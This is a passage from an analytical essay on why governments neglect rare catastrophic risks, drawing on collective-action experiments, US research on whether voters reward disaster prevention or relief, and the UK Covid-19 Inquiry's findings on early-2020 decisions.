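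The students' incentives explain most of this. Between 100 and 200 chips, one more chip reduced the chance of a €15 loss by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the player who bought it. Including the €0.05 that every chip earned, the player got back €0.20 on a chip that cost €1, the same return as in the ten-state example. The group got back €2. It would have done best by contributing 200 chips and removing the danger completely.

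The players gave more than the theory predicts for selfish people, which is nothing. About three in ten gave nothing, but more than a third gave exactly their ten cheap chips, perhaps as a compromise between their own interest and the group's. These contributions made little difference to the outcome, because a total of 100 chips or fewer gave no protection from the loss.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the collapse. The students practised for five rounds and answered test questions about the rules, and their average estimates of the threshold and the loss were close to the true averages. Most said afterwards that they did not feel betrayed or regret their choices.

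The pledges in these games bear on how well a government's promises predict its conduct. When players knew the threshold, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged. When they did not, 82% gave less than they had pledged if the loss was known, and 75% did so if it was not. Pledges were about as large in all four versions, so an observer who knew only the pledges could not have told which groups would keep them. The observer would have needed to consider whether keeping a pledge was in the player's interest.

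Barrett and Dannenberg see the same behaviour in climate negotiations. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, countries accepted a 2°C limit on warming and then pledged emission cuts too small to meet it. If uncertainty about thresholds is to blame, more alarming forecasts of the damage may achieve little, since uncertainty about the size of the loss made almost no difference in the laboratory. Barrett and Dannenberg would rather change incentives directly, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay outside a treaty, as the agreement to protect the ozone layer did.

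They describe failure under an uncertain threshold as practically certain, but that depends on how uncertain the threshold is. In the example of the ten states, suppose the number of payments needed is equally likely to be eight, nine or ten. The last payment is then worth two-thirds of a unit to the state that makes it, which is less than it costs. If the number is equally likely to be nine or ten, the last payment is worth exactly what it costs, and with any less uncertainty, cooperation can hold. In a later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg derived such a dividing line and tested it in the laboratory. Behaviour changed sharply around the line, as they had predicted. Better science might therefore not help cooperation for years, then help a great deal once the remaining uncertainty is small enough.

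It is less clear why groups with a known threshold did so much better in Magdeburg than in the 2008 game. Barrett and Dannenberg emphasise communication, and *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* supports them. That experiment compared groups of 3, 7 and 11 people with and without a minimal way of communicating, and found that communication reversed inaction. But the Magdeburg players also had five practice rounds, contributed in one step instead of ten, and knew that missing the target would certainly cost them money, any of which could have helped.

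### The tragedy of the uncommons

The students in Magdeburg failed although they understood the risk. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) that people and institutions often do not understand the rarest and worst dangers, or do not feel how serious they are. He starts from the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource, such as a fishery, each have a reason to take too much. Societies can overcome such problems because they see the stock shrinking and learn from experience to act together. They cannot learn this way from rare catastrophes, which he calls "uncommons" risks, because there may be no previous case and the first one may be too destructive for anyone to use what it taught.

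*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of a lecture by Wiener from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, names three causes of neglect: the unavailability heuristic, mass numbing and underdeterrence. The unavailability heuristic arises because people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, so a disaster that nobody remembers seems less likely than it is. Mass numbing means that concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a million possible deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than a thousand.

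Underdeterrence is an institutional cause of inaction. Courts and voters discourage carelessness by punishing it afterwards, but the harm can far exceed any punishment they can impose. For example, a company with assets of $1 billion might have a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The public's expected loss would be $500 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss would be $1 million. The company would therefore lose money by spending $2 million a year to remove the danger, even though the public would gain far more than that. Politicians face a similar limit, because losing office is the same penalty whether a thousand people die or a million.

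Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for costly protection against a danger than uncertainty about its likelihood, which people often cite. A city that is unsure how often its river floods can build a modest wall, watch what happens and raise it later, but nobody can adjust their defences this way against a danger that strikes only once.

Asian countries that had been through SARS or MERS had early success against COVID-19. This fits Wiener's account, since those outbreaks were small enough to survive but still frightening enough to be remembered. But it also shows that governments can learn about a larger danger from smaller events before it arrives, at least for pandemics. Wiener's argument is stronger for a supervolcano or an asteroid, which may give no smaller examples to learn from.

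The same mental habits can also produce too much action. *Availability Cascades*, by the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how public fear of a minor risk can feed on itself. A vivid case attracts attention, the attention makes the risk seem larger, and pressure grows on officials to regulate it. Their examples include the scare over Alar, a chemical that American growers used on apples. Kuran and Sunstein were worried enough about mass demands for regulation to propose insulating civil servants better from them. This is consistent with Wiener's distinction between salient risks that people have experienced, which worry the public more than experts, and uncommons risks, which worry experts more than the public. But mental shortcuts alone do not predict neglect. Much depends on whether someone can supply a vivid example, and a film or a campaign might do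 so for a catastrophe that has never happened.

The public may also be less indifferent than the theory requires. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2026) found robust majority support for prevention among Americans, even when it meant higher taxes or less relief. The disasters it covered were less extreme than the ones Wiener has in mind, so the finding only partly contradicts him. A more serious difficulty is that governments already recognise many of these dangers. Pandemic influenza headed the UK government's own list of catastrophes, so the officials who planned for it cannot have found the danger unavailable. For a government with such a list, underdeterrence probably explains neglect better than the psychological causes do.

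Wiener himself warns that a government taking precautions may prepare for the wrong catastrophe, or create a new danger while reducing an old one, which he calls a risk-risk trade-off. For instance, research on dangerous viruses might help prevent a pandemic, but a laboratory accident might start one. Justifying a particular measure therefore takes more than showing that people neglect rare risks.

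### From students and equations to governments

The players in these games were mostly students. Barrett and Dannenberg listed 20 comparable studies, and all but one used students. Their own players could win or lose a few tens of euros, did not know who the others were and finished within a single session. Ministers negotiate for years with people they know, spend other people's money and answer to voters at home.

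Some of these differences favour governments, and others work against them. Governments can make binding treaties and punish those who break them, which the students could not do. They also have far more at stake, which might make them more careful. But there are nearly 200 states instead of ten players, so each has less influence on the outcome and more reason to leave the work to others. Governments also have to argue about the probabilities, whereas the students had a spinning wheel whose range and probabilities everyone knew.

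Real countries are also unequal. *Resource heterogeneity* gave players between €20 and €60 instead of €40 each and described the resulting division of the burden as unjust. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports that poor players contributed disproportionately. The games' timing is unrealistic too, because a student who refused to pay lost money within the hour, whereas a government that neglects prevention may leave the loss to its successors. People usually care less about later losses, and a 2017 review of catastrophe-avoidance experiments by the psychologist Mark Hurlstone and others lists this discounting between generations among the variables that affect cooperation. The simple games may therefore make cooperation look easier than it is.

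The experiments are better evidence of what changes behaviour than of how often governments will succeed. Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to the four versions at random, so the uncertain threshold almost certainly caused the drop from 18 successes in 20 to none. But the students' success rate does not mean that nine in ten treaties with a clear threshold would work.

Formal models have a different weakness, which is that election results may not show which explanation is correct. Gailmard and Patty show that rational voters could produce underinvestment in prevention, but so could voters who are short-sighted or who never notice prevention at all. *Learning about Voter Rationality*, an article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, makes a related point about disasters. A hurricane gives voters a chance to learn how competent an incumbent is, so its effect on the vote cannot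 show by itself whether they were rational or were blaming a politician for the weather. Whether Gailmard and Patty's mechanism was at work in a particular country depends on what its voters knew about prevention spending and whether they suspected the motives of the politicians who proposed it.

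## Election returns and survey experiments: do voters reward prevention?

Models can explain why voters might punish spending on prevention, but testing whether they do requires election results. The best-known results come from the United States, where Healy and Malhotra found that presidents gain votes by spending on relief after a disaster but not by spending on prevention beforehand. In later surveys, however, most Americans say they prefer prevention to relief and would vote for a politician who funded it. Both findings may be right, in which case short-sighted voters are only part of the reason governments neglect known dangers.

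### Federal spending and the presidential vote, 1988 to 2004

Healy and Malhotra matched federal disaster spending to the vote in almost all of America's 3,141 counties at five presidential elections. They took the spending figures from a Census Bureau series that records federal payments by county and programme, and used the official programme descriptions to separate relief from preparedness. Relief included compensation to farmers for lost crops, grants to families and money for clearing debris. Preparedness covered prevention as a whole, including flood-control works, beach protection, firefighter training and planning for earthquakes and hurricanes. They left out a large programme of grants to fire departments that followed the 11 September 2001 attacks, because most of it concerned terrorism, but including it barely changed the results.

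Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of nearly 16 to 1. The imbalance grew. In the three years before the 1988 election, it spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. Before the 2004 election, it spent 5 cents, even counting the grants to fire departments.

Healy and Malhotra used county fixed effects to remove lasting differences between counties, since a county on the Gulf Coast gets more relief than one in Vermont and also votes differently for reasons unrelated to hurricanes. They used year fixed effects to remove national swings, such as those caused by a recession. They were therefore testing whether the president's party did better than usual in a county when that county had received more money than usual. They also controlled for the party's previous vote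 there. This control matters because relief partly followed votes. A county received 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point it had given the president's party in the previous election.

If relief rose from $1 to $10 per person in the three years before an election, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or roughly one additional vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Given the margin of error, the same increase in preparedness spending could have gained the party at most about 0.12 points.

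Even with fixed effects, some of the gain could come from campaigning, because a president who sends relief to a county might also campaign harder there. Relief also does not guarantee voters' gratitude. Washington delivered more than $94.8 billion to the Gulf Coast after Hurricane Katrina, yet the Republicans lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suspect that voters remembered the mishandled first days, which dominated the news, better than the money that came later.

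### How they value a dollar of prevention

Healy and Malhotra also estimated what the country loses by spending so little on prevention. They compared the damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles, again using county and year fixed effects. A 1% increase in spending was associated with 0.105% less damage. Disasters caused an average of $47.0 billion of damage per cycle (the three years before an election) in the 1996, 2000 and 2004 cycles. A 1% increase in spending would therefore have cost $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 per dollar in a single cycle.

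A levee keeps protecting people after that, but it wears out, and the money spent on it could have earned interest elsewhere. With 6% annual depreciation and 4% interest, the protection in each cycle is worth about two-thirds as much as in the one before. Over all future cycles, the protection is worth about $15 per dollar spent.

People often repeat this figure without its uncertainty. The standard error of the damage estimate alone implies a 95% range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over projects that governments chose to fund, and if they funded the most urgent ones first, the next dollar would achieve less. But even $3 for $1 is a good return. Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending an extra dollar per person in 2000, a total of $291 million, would have left the country about $4 billion better off.

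### Five possible reasons for the missing reward

Healy and Malhotra considered five reasons why relief might win votes when prevention does not, and could test most of them at least roughly.

| Possible reason | Why it would favour relief | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collectiveness | Relief often reaches households as cash, while prevention usually benefits a whole area | Separate payments to individuals from collective spending | Only relief paid to individuals won votes |
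| Observability and media priming | Relief is dramatic and reporters cover it | See whether larger prevention projects won votes | They did not, but there were no data on news coverage |
| Temporal attribution | A project may pay off under a later president | Count only projects that began and ended in one term | Still no reward |
| Counterfactual calculation | Nobody sees the damage that a project prevented | None | Unresolved |
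| Shortsightedness | Relief helps at once and prevention helps later | Compare spending in the last year before the election with spending over three years | Similar effects |

The clearest result is that voters rewarded grants to families and farmers but not collective aid, such as money to help local governments clear debris after the same disasters. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so it is unknown whether prevention would win votes if it too were paid to households.

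The test of shortsightedness can detect voters who forget what a president did two years ago, but not voters who care little about a flood ten years from now. Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the voters they studied are not forgetful. They call these voters myopic because the voters seem unwilling to spend money before a disaster, writing that "voters seem interested only in the cure". They infer this from votes, and the study contains no direct evidence of what anyone wanted.

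### Asking voters directly

Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short set out to supply that evidence in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in the summer and autumn of 2021, and 2,104 in the autumn of 2023. After explaining how prevention differs from relief and noting that more spending might mean higher taxes, they asked which of the two the government should put first. In 2021, 69% chose prevention and 20% chose relief. A strong majority chose prevention even among Trump voters, Republicans and people with little trust in government.

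A survey company recruited participants to fill quotas rather than at random, and the researchers weighted the answers to resemble the national population. People who join survey panels may differ from other Americans in ways that weighting cannot correct, so the figure of 69% is less certain than it would be in a random sample of the same size. The wording may also have made prevention more appealing. The researchers defined it as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", but a levee or an evacuation plan usually only makes a disaster less harmful.

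Gilens and his colleagues therefore tested how firmly people held these views. Half of the respondents read nine reasons for putting prevention first and rated their agreement with that priority, then did the same with ten reasons for putting relief first. The other half started with relief, so they had read both sides before they rated prevention.

On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the case for it and 0.72 among those who had also read counterarguments. For putting relief first, the averages were 0.61 and 0.55. Counterarguments lowered support for both by about the same amount, and prevention stayed well ahead. The absolute levels are less informative, because people often agree with whatever proposal they are shown, and some respondents must have agreed to put both first.

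The respondents also rated a hypothetical governor seeking re-election. In different versions, the governor had raised spending on prevention or on relief, paying for it with higher taxes and cuts to other programmes, or had refused to. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. It increased the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief.

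This result is hard to reconcile with Gailmard and Patty's model, in which voters take a prevention programme as a sign that a politician may be corrupt. Respondents also gave only moderate weight to the risk of misspent money as a reason to prefer relief. Gilens and colleagues compare prevention with defence, which the public strongly supports even though waste is also hard to detect there and the benefits are also spread over everyone.

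Survey respondents face no consequences for saying they would vote for a governor, so the researchers also looked at real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preventing or preparing for natural disasters. State legislatures had put 11 of these to voters at general elections, and nine passed (82%), compared with 75% of all such referendums over a similar period. The difference means little with so few measures, since one more defeat would have lowered the rate to 73%. Legislators may also have waited until a recent disaster made approval likely. The results do show that voters will often pay for prevention when it is on the ballot. Texans, for example, approved $800 million for flood mitigation.

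Only one of the 12 measures, California's Proposition 1E of 2006, had a statewide poll that the researchers could compare with the result. The measure raised $4.1 billion for flood control. About 60% of likely voters with an opinion supported it two weeks before the election, and it passed with 64% of the vote. Healy and Malhotra draw a different lesson from the measure, noting that experts had called the danger to California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but the state took large-scale action only after Katrina, which supporters of the measure cited on the ballot.

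The pandemic could have produced a similar burst of concern in the 2021 survey. By 2023, support for spending more had fallen by 6.6 points for prevention and 3.0 points for relief, but people still strongly preferred to put prevention first. The 2023 survey also varied whether the questions referred to natural disasters, public health disasters or both, and support for prevention spending was nearly the same for floods and storms as for epidemics. The findings are therefore more relevant to pandemics than those of Healy and Malhotra, who studied preparedness programmes that dealt almost entirely with fires, floods, storms and earthquakes.

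### One survey answer and two readings

In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans how they would divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who received no extra information, the median allocation to preparedness was $48 million and the mean was about $44 million.

Bechtel and Mannino conclude that the public wants to spend significantly less than half on preparedness, and they treat voters' reluctance as a possible cause of underinvestment. Gilens and colleagues cite the same median as evidence of mass support for prevention. The two teams use different benchmarks. If a dollar of prevention saves several dollars of damage, we might expect people who understood this to give it much more than half. But by Bechtel and Mannino's count, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between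 1985 and 2010. At that ratio, preparedness would get about $3 million of the $100 million.

The second benchmark is better for explaining why governments spend so little. A government that followed even the mean answer would increase the share for preparedness more than tenfold. Bechtel and Mannino's benchmark is more useful for judging whether voters would choose the best policy, and by that standard they probably would not. Some respondents may also have had no firm view and simply split the money roughly in half.

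Bechtel and Mannino then looked for what makes people favour preparedness. People who had lived through a disaster in the past ten years allocated no more to preparedness than others did, and neither did people in counties with more recorded injuries or damage. The most patient respondents gave preparedness about $2 million more than the least patient, so voters' short-sightedness plays a part, though apparently a small one.

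The public may still learn from disasters. These comparisons are between individuals at a single time, so they could miss a change in views among people who live nowhere near a catastrophe but see it on national television. Two-thirds of voters in Los Angeles County supported Proposition 1E, although most of the money was for levees elsewhere.

Information had a modest effect. Some respondents read that, according to experts, more investment in preparedness could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. They allocated about $5 million more to preparedness than those who had not read this. In a separate question, respondents considered a dam that would prevent about $20 million in flood damage and cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. Average support was 6.8 out of 10 at $2 million and 6.3 at $14 million. The difference is statistically clear but small for a sevenfold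 change in price.

Short argues in Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) that people may judge prevention by a general sense that it is wise rather than by its rate of return. He points to the proverb that an ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure, which some respondents in his survey quoted unprompted. Moral values may also affect support. *The Moral Foundations of Preparedness* (2024), a preprint on another online experiment, reports that people who put more weight on care and fairness were more supportive of federal preparedness spending.

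*Prevention or relief* (2026), a flood experiment from Stony Brook University, compared support for prevention and relief when people knew equally well what each would do. American participants read about a fictional community threatened by flooding, whose residents were either cooperative or uncooperative towards government policies, and rated a policy of either prevention or relief. Participants supported prevention more than relief when the residents were uncooperative, and did not support relief more when the residents were cooperative.

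Kim's *Prevention or Relief*, a student poster from the same university, describes what appears to be an earlier version of this design. Kim recruited 397 people online and described an $80 million tax plan that would cost the average taxpayer about $100. The money would either build a drainage canal before a flood or restore the town after it. The town's residents either promised to obey evacuation orders or vowed to defy them. Defiance reduced support for relief but not for prevention, which suggests that voters consider whether disaster victims deserve help, but not whether the people a canal would protect deserve it. If so, relief does not always win support more easily than prevention.

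### How voters can favour prevention and never reward it

The simplest explanation for the difference between the surveys and the election returns is that voters rarely hear about prevention. Gilens and his colleagues told every respondent what the governor had done. In a real election, few voters will know that their county received a grant to improve its drains, whereas relief follows an event that everyone has heard about. The federal government also spent far less on preparedness than on relief in the three years before the 2000 election, at $1.59 per person compared with $34.50.

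A rough calculation shows how few voters would have to notice prevention spending for its electoral reward to go undetected. If 60% of voters notice a rise in relief spending, and each becomes 1.3 percentage points more likely to vote for the president's party, the party gains 0.78 points, close to Healy and Malhotra's estimate. If only 2% notice an equal rise in prevention spending, but respond 3.3 times as strongly, as voters did to the hypothetical governors, the party gains less than 0.1 points, too little for Healy and Malhotra to have detected. If 5% noticed, the gain would be about 0.2 points, which their margin of error rules out.

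If people voted the way they answer surveys, the invisibility of prevention could explain the missing reward only if almost nobody noticed it. More likely, real voters respond less to prevention than survey respondents do, because party loyalty, the economy and much else compete for their attention on election day. In that case, more voters could have noticed prevention without producing a measurable gain in votes.

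Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, gives some support to the visibility explanation. FEMA gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in preparing for disasters, which made the work unusually noticeable. Between 1996 and 2000, the vote share of the Democrats, who held the presidency, changed 1.9% more favourably in participating counties than in others. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme was credited with limiting the damage.

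Healy and Malhotra's other results fit the explanation less well. Voters did not reward larger prevention projects, although these should be easier to notice. That test is not decisive, because a big levee may get little news coverage and residents may not know who paid for it. Debris removal is a bigger problem for the explanation, because it takes place in full view just after a disaster and still earned no votes, while payments to individuals did.

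This suggests that some of the reward for relief is gratitude for money received. The survey experiments could not capture that, because they gave respondents no money. Someone may sincerely tell a survey that they prefer a governor who prevents floods, but after a flood ruins their kitchen, they may vote for the president who sent a federal grant to repair it. Gilens and colleagues reply that material self-interest seldom dominates people's views on policy. That may be true of the public as a whole, but relief goes mainly to places hit by a disaster, where self-interest is strongest.

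Attention to prevention can also fade quickly after a disaster. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection and levees as their top concern. Asking for one answer instead of two would lower the figure somewhat, but hardly by that much. People may still have wanted the levees repaired but become more worried about other things. Even so, politicians would have had less incentive to spend money on levees.

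Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. In Germany, Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found large and lasting electoral gains from timely flood relief, but they did not measure the effect of spending on prevention. In *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, Morvan and Paty (2024) later examined the role of prevention policies, and the preprint *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* argues for the claim in its title.

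### What politicians think voters want

A popular policy can go unfunded if politicians believe that voters don't want it. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed American state legislators and the public. They found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and that legislators and the public were both open to spending more on preparedness. But legislators reported being less responsive to attentive voters' preferences on preparedness than on relief.

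Gilens and colleagues report that legislators also wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, adds that legislators favour relief because they assume it will help them to be re-elected. A legislator who misreads voters might change course after seeing a poll, but one who knows what voters want and gives it less weight probably would not.

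Respondents in the study learned what their state was spending on prevention and on relief, and on average they thought it should spend about six times as much on each. That would leave the balance between the two roughly unchanged, so the study does not show that the public wants to shift money from relief to prevention. Unlike respondents in Bechtel and Mannino's survey, they did not have to choose between the two.

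Politicians' beliefs about voters seem to pose a similar problem in Canada. A 2023 study by Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas, cited by Gilens and colleagues, found that local officials there were more supportive of long-term investments if they believed that voters did not focus on the short term. This is only a correlation, and officials who already favour such investments may like to think that voters agree with them. An American experiment gives better evidence that press attention can change what officials support. Researchers told randomly chosen local officials that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding, and those officials became more willing to support repairs that required a substantial tax increase.

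Even if voters want prevention, a legislator can be right that it doesn't win votes. On Healy and Malhotra's evidence, if voters never hear about prevention, a politician has a better chance of re-election by spending the money on relief instead. The belief that prevention doesn't win votes can also sustain itself, because politicians who hold it have little reason to publicise prevention. Voters then don't hear about it or reward it, and later politicians can draw the same conclusion from the results.

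Short advises officials to feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention. He says a backlash is unlikely if the spending is not wasteful, both parties support the project and officials explain why it is needed. These conditions are hard to meet, and avoiding a backlash does not necessarily win votes. Georgia Tech goes further, reporting that Americans act on their opinions by voting for candidates who put prevention first. The referendums do not show this, because people were voting on specific measures, and the only candidates in the research were hypothetical.

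The surveys make it hard to blame governments' neglect of prevention mainly on what voters want. Voters may still be short-sighted in what they notice and remember, but politicians decide how much to tell them, and some politicians misjudge what voters would support. Researchers could test directly whether voters reward prevention they hear about by publicising real projects in randomly chosen counties before an election and comparing the votes there with those in other counties. Healy and Malhotra called for similar experiments in 2009.

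## Official inquiries and interviews: how warnings were handled inside government

Voters' inattention to prevention may help explain why Britain entered 2020 badly prepared, but it can't explain what ministers did once a new virus was spreading. The best sources on that are official inquiries, which can obtain minutes and private messages and question officials under oath. The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) reports that Heather Hallett's team examined 166 witnesses and judged 180,000 documents relevant for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, which deals with political decisions. The inquiry's evidence suggests that warnings reached governments fairly quickly in early 2020 and that most of the delay came afterwards.

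### From the first reports to the first lockdown

On 31 December 2019, the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China. Some scientists saw the danger early. Mark Woolhouse told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had been alarmed since about 8 January, and later that month he emailed his concerns to Catherine Calderwood, Scotland's chief medical officer.

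On 22 January 2020, a WHO committee met to consider whether the COVID-19 outbreak was an international emergency, but the WHO did not declare one until 30 January. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response for the WHO in *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021), thought the WHO should have declared the emergency at that first meeting, Medical Brief reported. The panel also called February 2020 "a lost month" because many more countries could have acted to contain the virus, according to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*.

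The second criticism makes the first less important. If most governments did little for a month after the WHO raised its highest alarm, raising it eight days sooner would probably have made little difference.

*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) says that Patrick Vallance, the UK government's chief scientific adviser, held a first precautionary meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) about the virus on 22 January. Two days later, Matt Hancock, the health secretary, chaired a meeting about it at COBR, the government's emergency committee. The UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all knew of a worst case in which 80% of the population would catch the virus, yet Dunton reported that the inquiry found they had lost the month of February. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair a COBR meeting on the outbreak until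 2 March.

The government initially tried to slow the virus rather than stop it. By 13 March, it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated and that this approach could overwhelm hospitals, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. On 16 March, the government advised people to avoid social contact and told households with symptoms to stay at home. On 23 March, it ordered everyone to stay at home, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*.

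The United States followed a similar course, although it never held a comparable national inquiry. The nearest equivalent is *Lessons from the Covid War* (2023) by the Covid Crisis Group, 34 experts led by Philip Zelikow, who had directed the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The US government restricted travel from China at the start of February but did not use the time well. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent laboratories a faulty test, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own until 29 February. On 25 February, Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, publicly warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe. President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. The group blames institutions that were not built for such a crisis more than a lack of scientific knowledge. It also argues that Trump made matters worse.

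### A plan for influenza

In January 2020, the UK's only pandemic strategy was nine years old and dealt with influenza. It assumed nobody could stop a new pandemic virus from spreading, so it focused on treating the sick and coping with the deaths. Hallett found in her first report that the strategy paid too little attention to preventing infections, and that officials practically abandoned it once the pandemic began. They then had to improvise measures the strategy had barely considered, including mass quarantine and closing much of the economy.

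The strategy also affected how much the government knew about the spread of infection. A country that doesn't intend to trace every case has little reason to maintain a large testing system, and none of the four nations had one ready to expand. On 12 March, the government limited testing mainly to hospital patients because it could not test everyone with symptoms. Hallett's second report compares Public Health England's budget of £287 million for 2019–20 with the £37 billion that the government later allocated to NHS Test and Trace. The two figures are not directly comparable, since no country would run a mass testing programme in an ordinary year. But Vallance told the inquiry that years of cuts to the agency's science budget must have affected its ability to work on a large scale, and argued that public health science needs continuous funding, much as an army does in peacetime.

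In February 2016, Public Health England ran Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, a coronavirus disease like COVID-19. Participants asked for a plan comparing quarantine with self-isolation for people who had been in contact with a case. The government would have needed such a plan in February 2020, but it had not prepared to use either measure on a large scale. Cygnus, the influenza exercise held later in 2016, produced 22 recommendations. The government had completed eight of them by June 2020, partly because planning for a no-deal Brexit had taken staff away.

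Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the swine flu pandemic found that the government did not make good use of its behavioural scientists. Hallett found that the same problem recurred in 2020. During the mpox outbreak of 2022, modellers, clinicians and behavioural experts were again working too separately, even though officials had just seen the harm this caused during COVID-19.

Exercises and reviews create extra work for people who already have other jobs, and few people outside government notice if it never gets done. That could explain why the lessons lapsed without anyone deciding to reject them. It is harder to estimate how many lives acting on them would have saved, because several of the Cygnus recommendations concerned the consequences of a large influenza epidemic rather than ways to stop a coronavirus.

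### Who was responsible

In British emergencies, one department usually takes the lead, and ministers elsewhere rely on what it tells them. In early 2020, the lead department was the Department of Health and Social Care. According to Tevye Markson's report for Civil Service World (2025), Hancock assured Downing Street that his department could cope, and Chris Wormald, its most senior civil servant, failed to correct the false impression this gave. Hancock later accepted under oath that the department's preparations had been seriously inadequate, as lead counsel reminded him at a public hearing (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 November 2023*, 2023).

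The inquiry found that such assurances, along with a widespread belief that the UK was well prepared, helped keep decision-makers from recognising the threat. This is a weakness of the lead-department system itself, because the people best placed to judge a department's readiness are also those who would be embarrassed if it were found unprepared.

In Wales, an unclear division of responsibility between two scientific advisers delayed the government's participation in SAGE. SAGE invited Peter Halligan, the Welsh government's chief scientific adviser, to its first meeting, but he did not go because health was not part of his job. Rob Orford, the Welsh chief scientific adviser for health, had raised the overlap with Halligan in August 2019, but nobody had resolved it. On 5 February 2020, Orford asked why only Halligan had been invited. Orford first attended on 11 February as an observer, and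 SAGE made him a full participant on 5 March. Public Health Wales, which had relevant expertise, did not routinely speak to ministers directly. Mark Drakeford, then Wales's first minister, told the inquiry he could not rule out that hearing its views more directly would have changed what his government did.

Northern Ireland depended even more on individuals. It was not invited to the first SAGE meeting, and Ian Young, its health department's chief scientific adviser, was on sick leave from 12 February to 23 March. Ministers had no group to interpret SAGE's papers for them until Young set one up on 27 April.

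These gaps probably didn't cause the late lockdown. Scientists from all four nations had other ways to share information, including regular meetings between their chief medical officers from 24 January. The UK government also had full access to SAGE and was just as late. But without the gaps, a devolved government might have used its own analysis to act sooner or challenge the UK government's approach. The inquiry found that the devolved governments instead relied too heavily on the UK government to lead.

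### What ministers asked their scientists

SAGE gives ministers a consensus view on scientific questions but does not recommend policy. Hallett judged that it generally worked well, and more than 350 scientists took part over two years. But the UK government never clearly told SAGE what it was trying to achieve. Scientists can advise on how to keep the peak below hospital capacity, or on how to keep infections as low as possible until there is a vaccine, but these goals require different measures. If nobody chooses between them, advisers may assume an objective that ministers never consciously adopted.

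The minutes of SAGE's meeting on 13 March 2020 suggest that this happened. They record a unanimous view that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. That prediction is reasonable if restrictions end and nothing else has changed, but it is a much weaker argument against suppression if a government can use the time gained to expand testing, improve treatment or wait for a vaccine. Whether the time gained justified the restrictions was a political decision, and SAGE had no instructions to assess it.

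SAGE's composition may also have narrowed its advice. It recruited participants through existing professional networks, so it had no systematic way of ensuring a broad range of expertise, according to the executive summary of Hallett's second report. Graham Medley, co-chair of the modelling group, told the inquiry that the group's links with the behavioural science group were at first "non-existent".

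One consequence was confusion about "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would soon tire of restrictions and that the government should therefore not impose them too early. Whatever its source, the idea gave ministers a scientific-sounding reason to wait. In March 2020, more than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence behind it. Hallett cites behavioural fatigue as an example of advice for which nobody was clearly accountable, because several teams inside government were working on behaviour at once.

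Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser at the time, accuses the inquiry of rewriting history to protect the experts. In a statement reported by BBC News, he wrote that scientists had been "completely wrong" on most of the big questions at the start of 2020. Cummings is defending his own record, and he declined the chance to respond to the inquiry's criticisms before publication. But the minutes of 13 March partly support him. For much of that period, ministers were following the prevailing scientific advice, not refusing scientists' demands for a lockdown. The inquiry's criticism of ministers is more persuasive where it concerns what only ministers could provide, including a clear objective and a sense of urgency.

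### What a week of waiting costs

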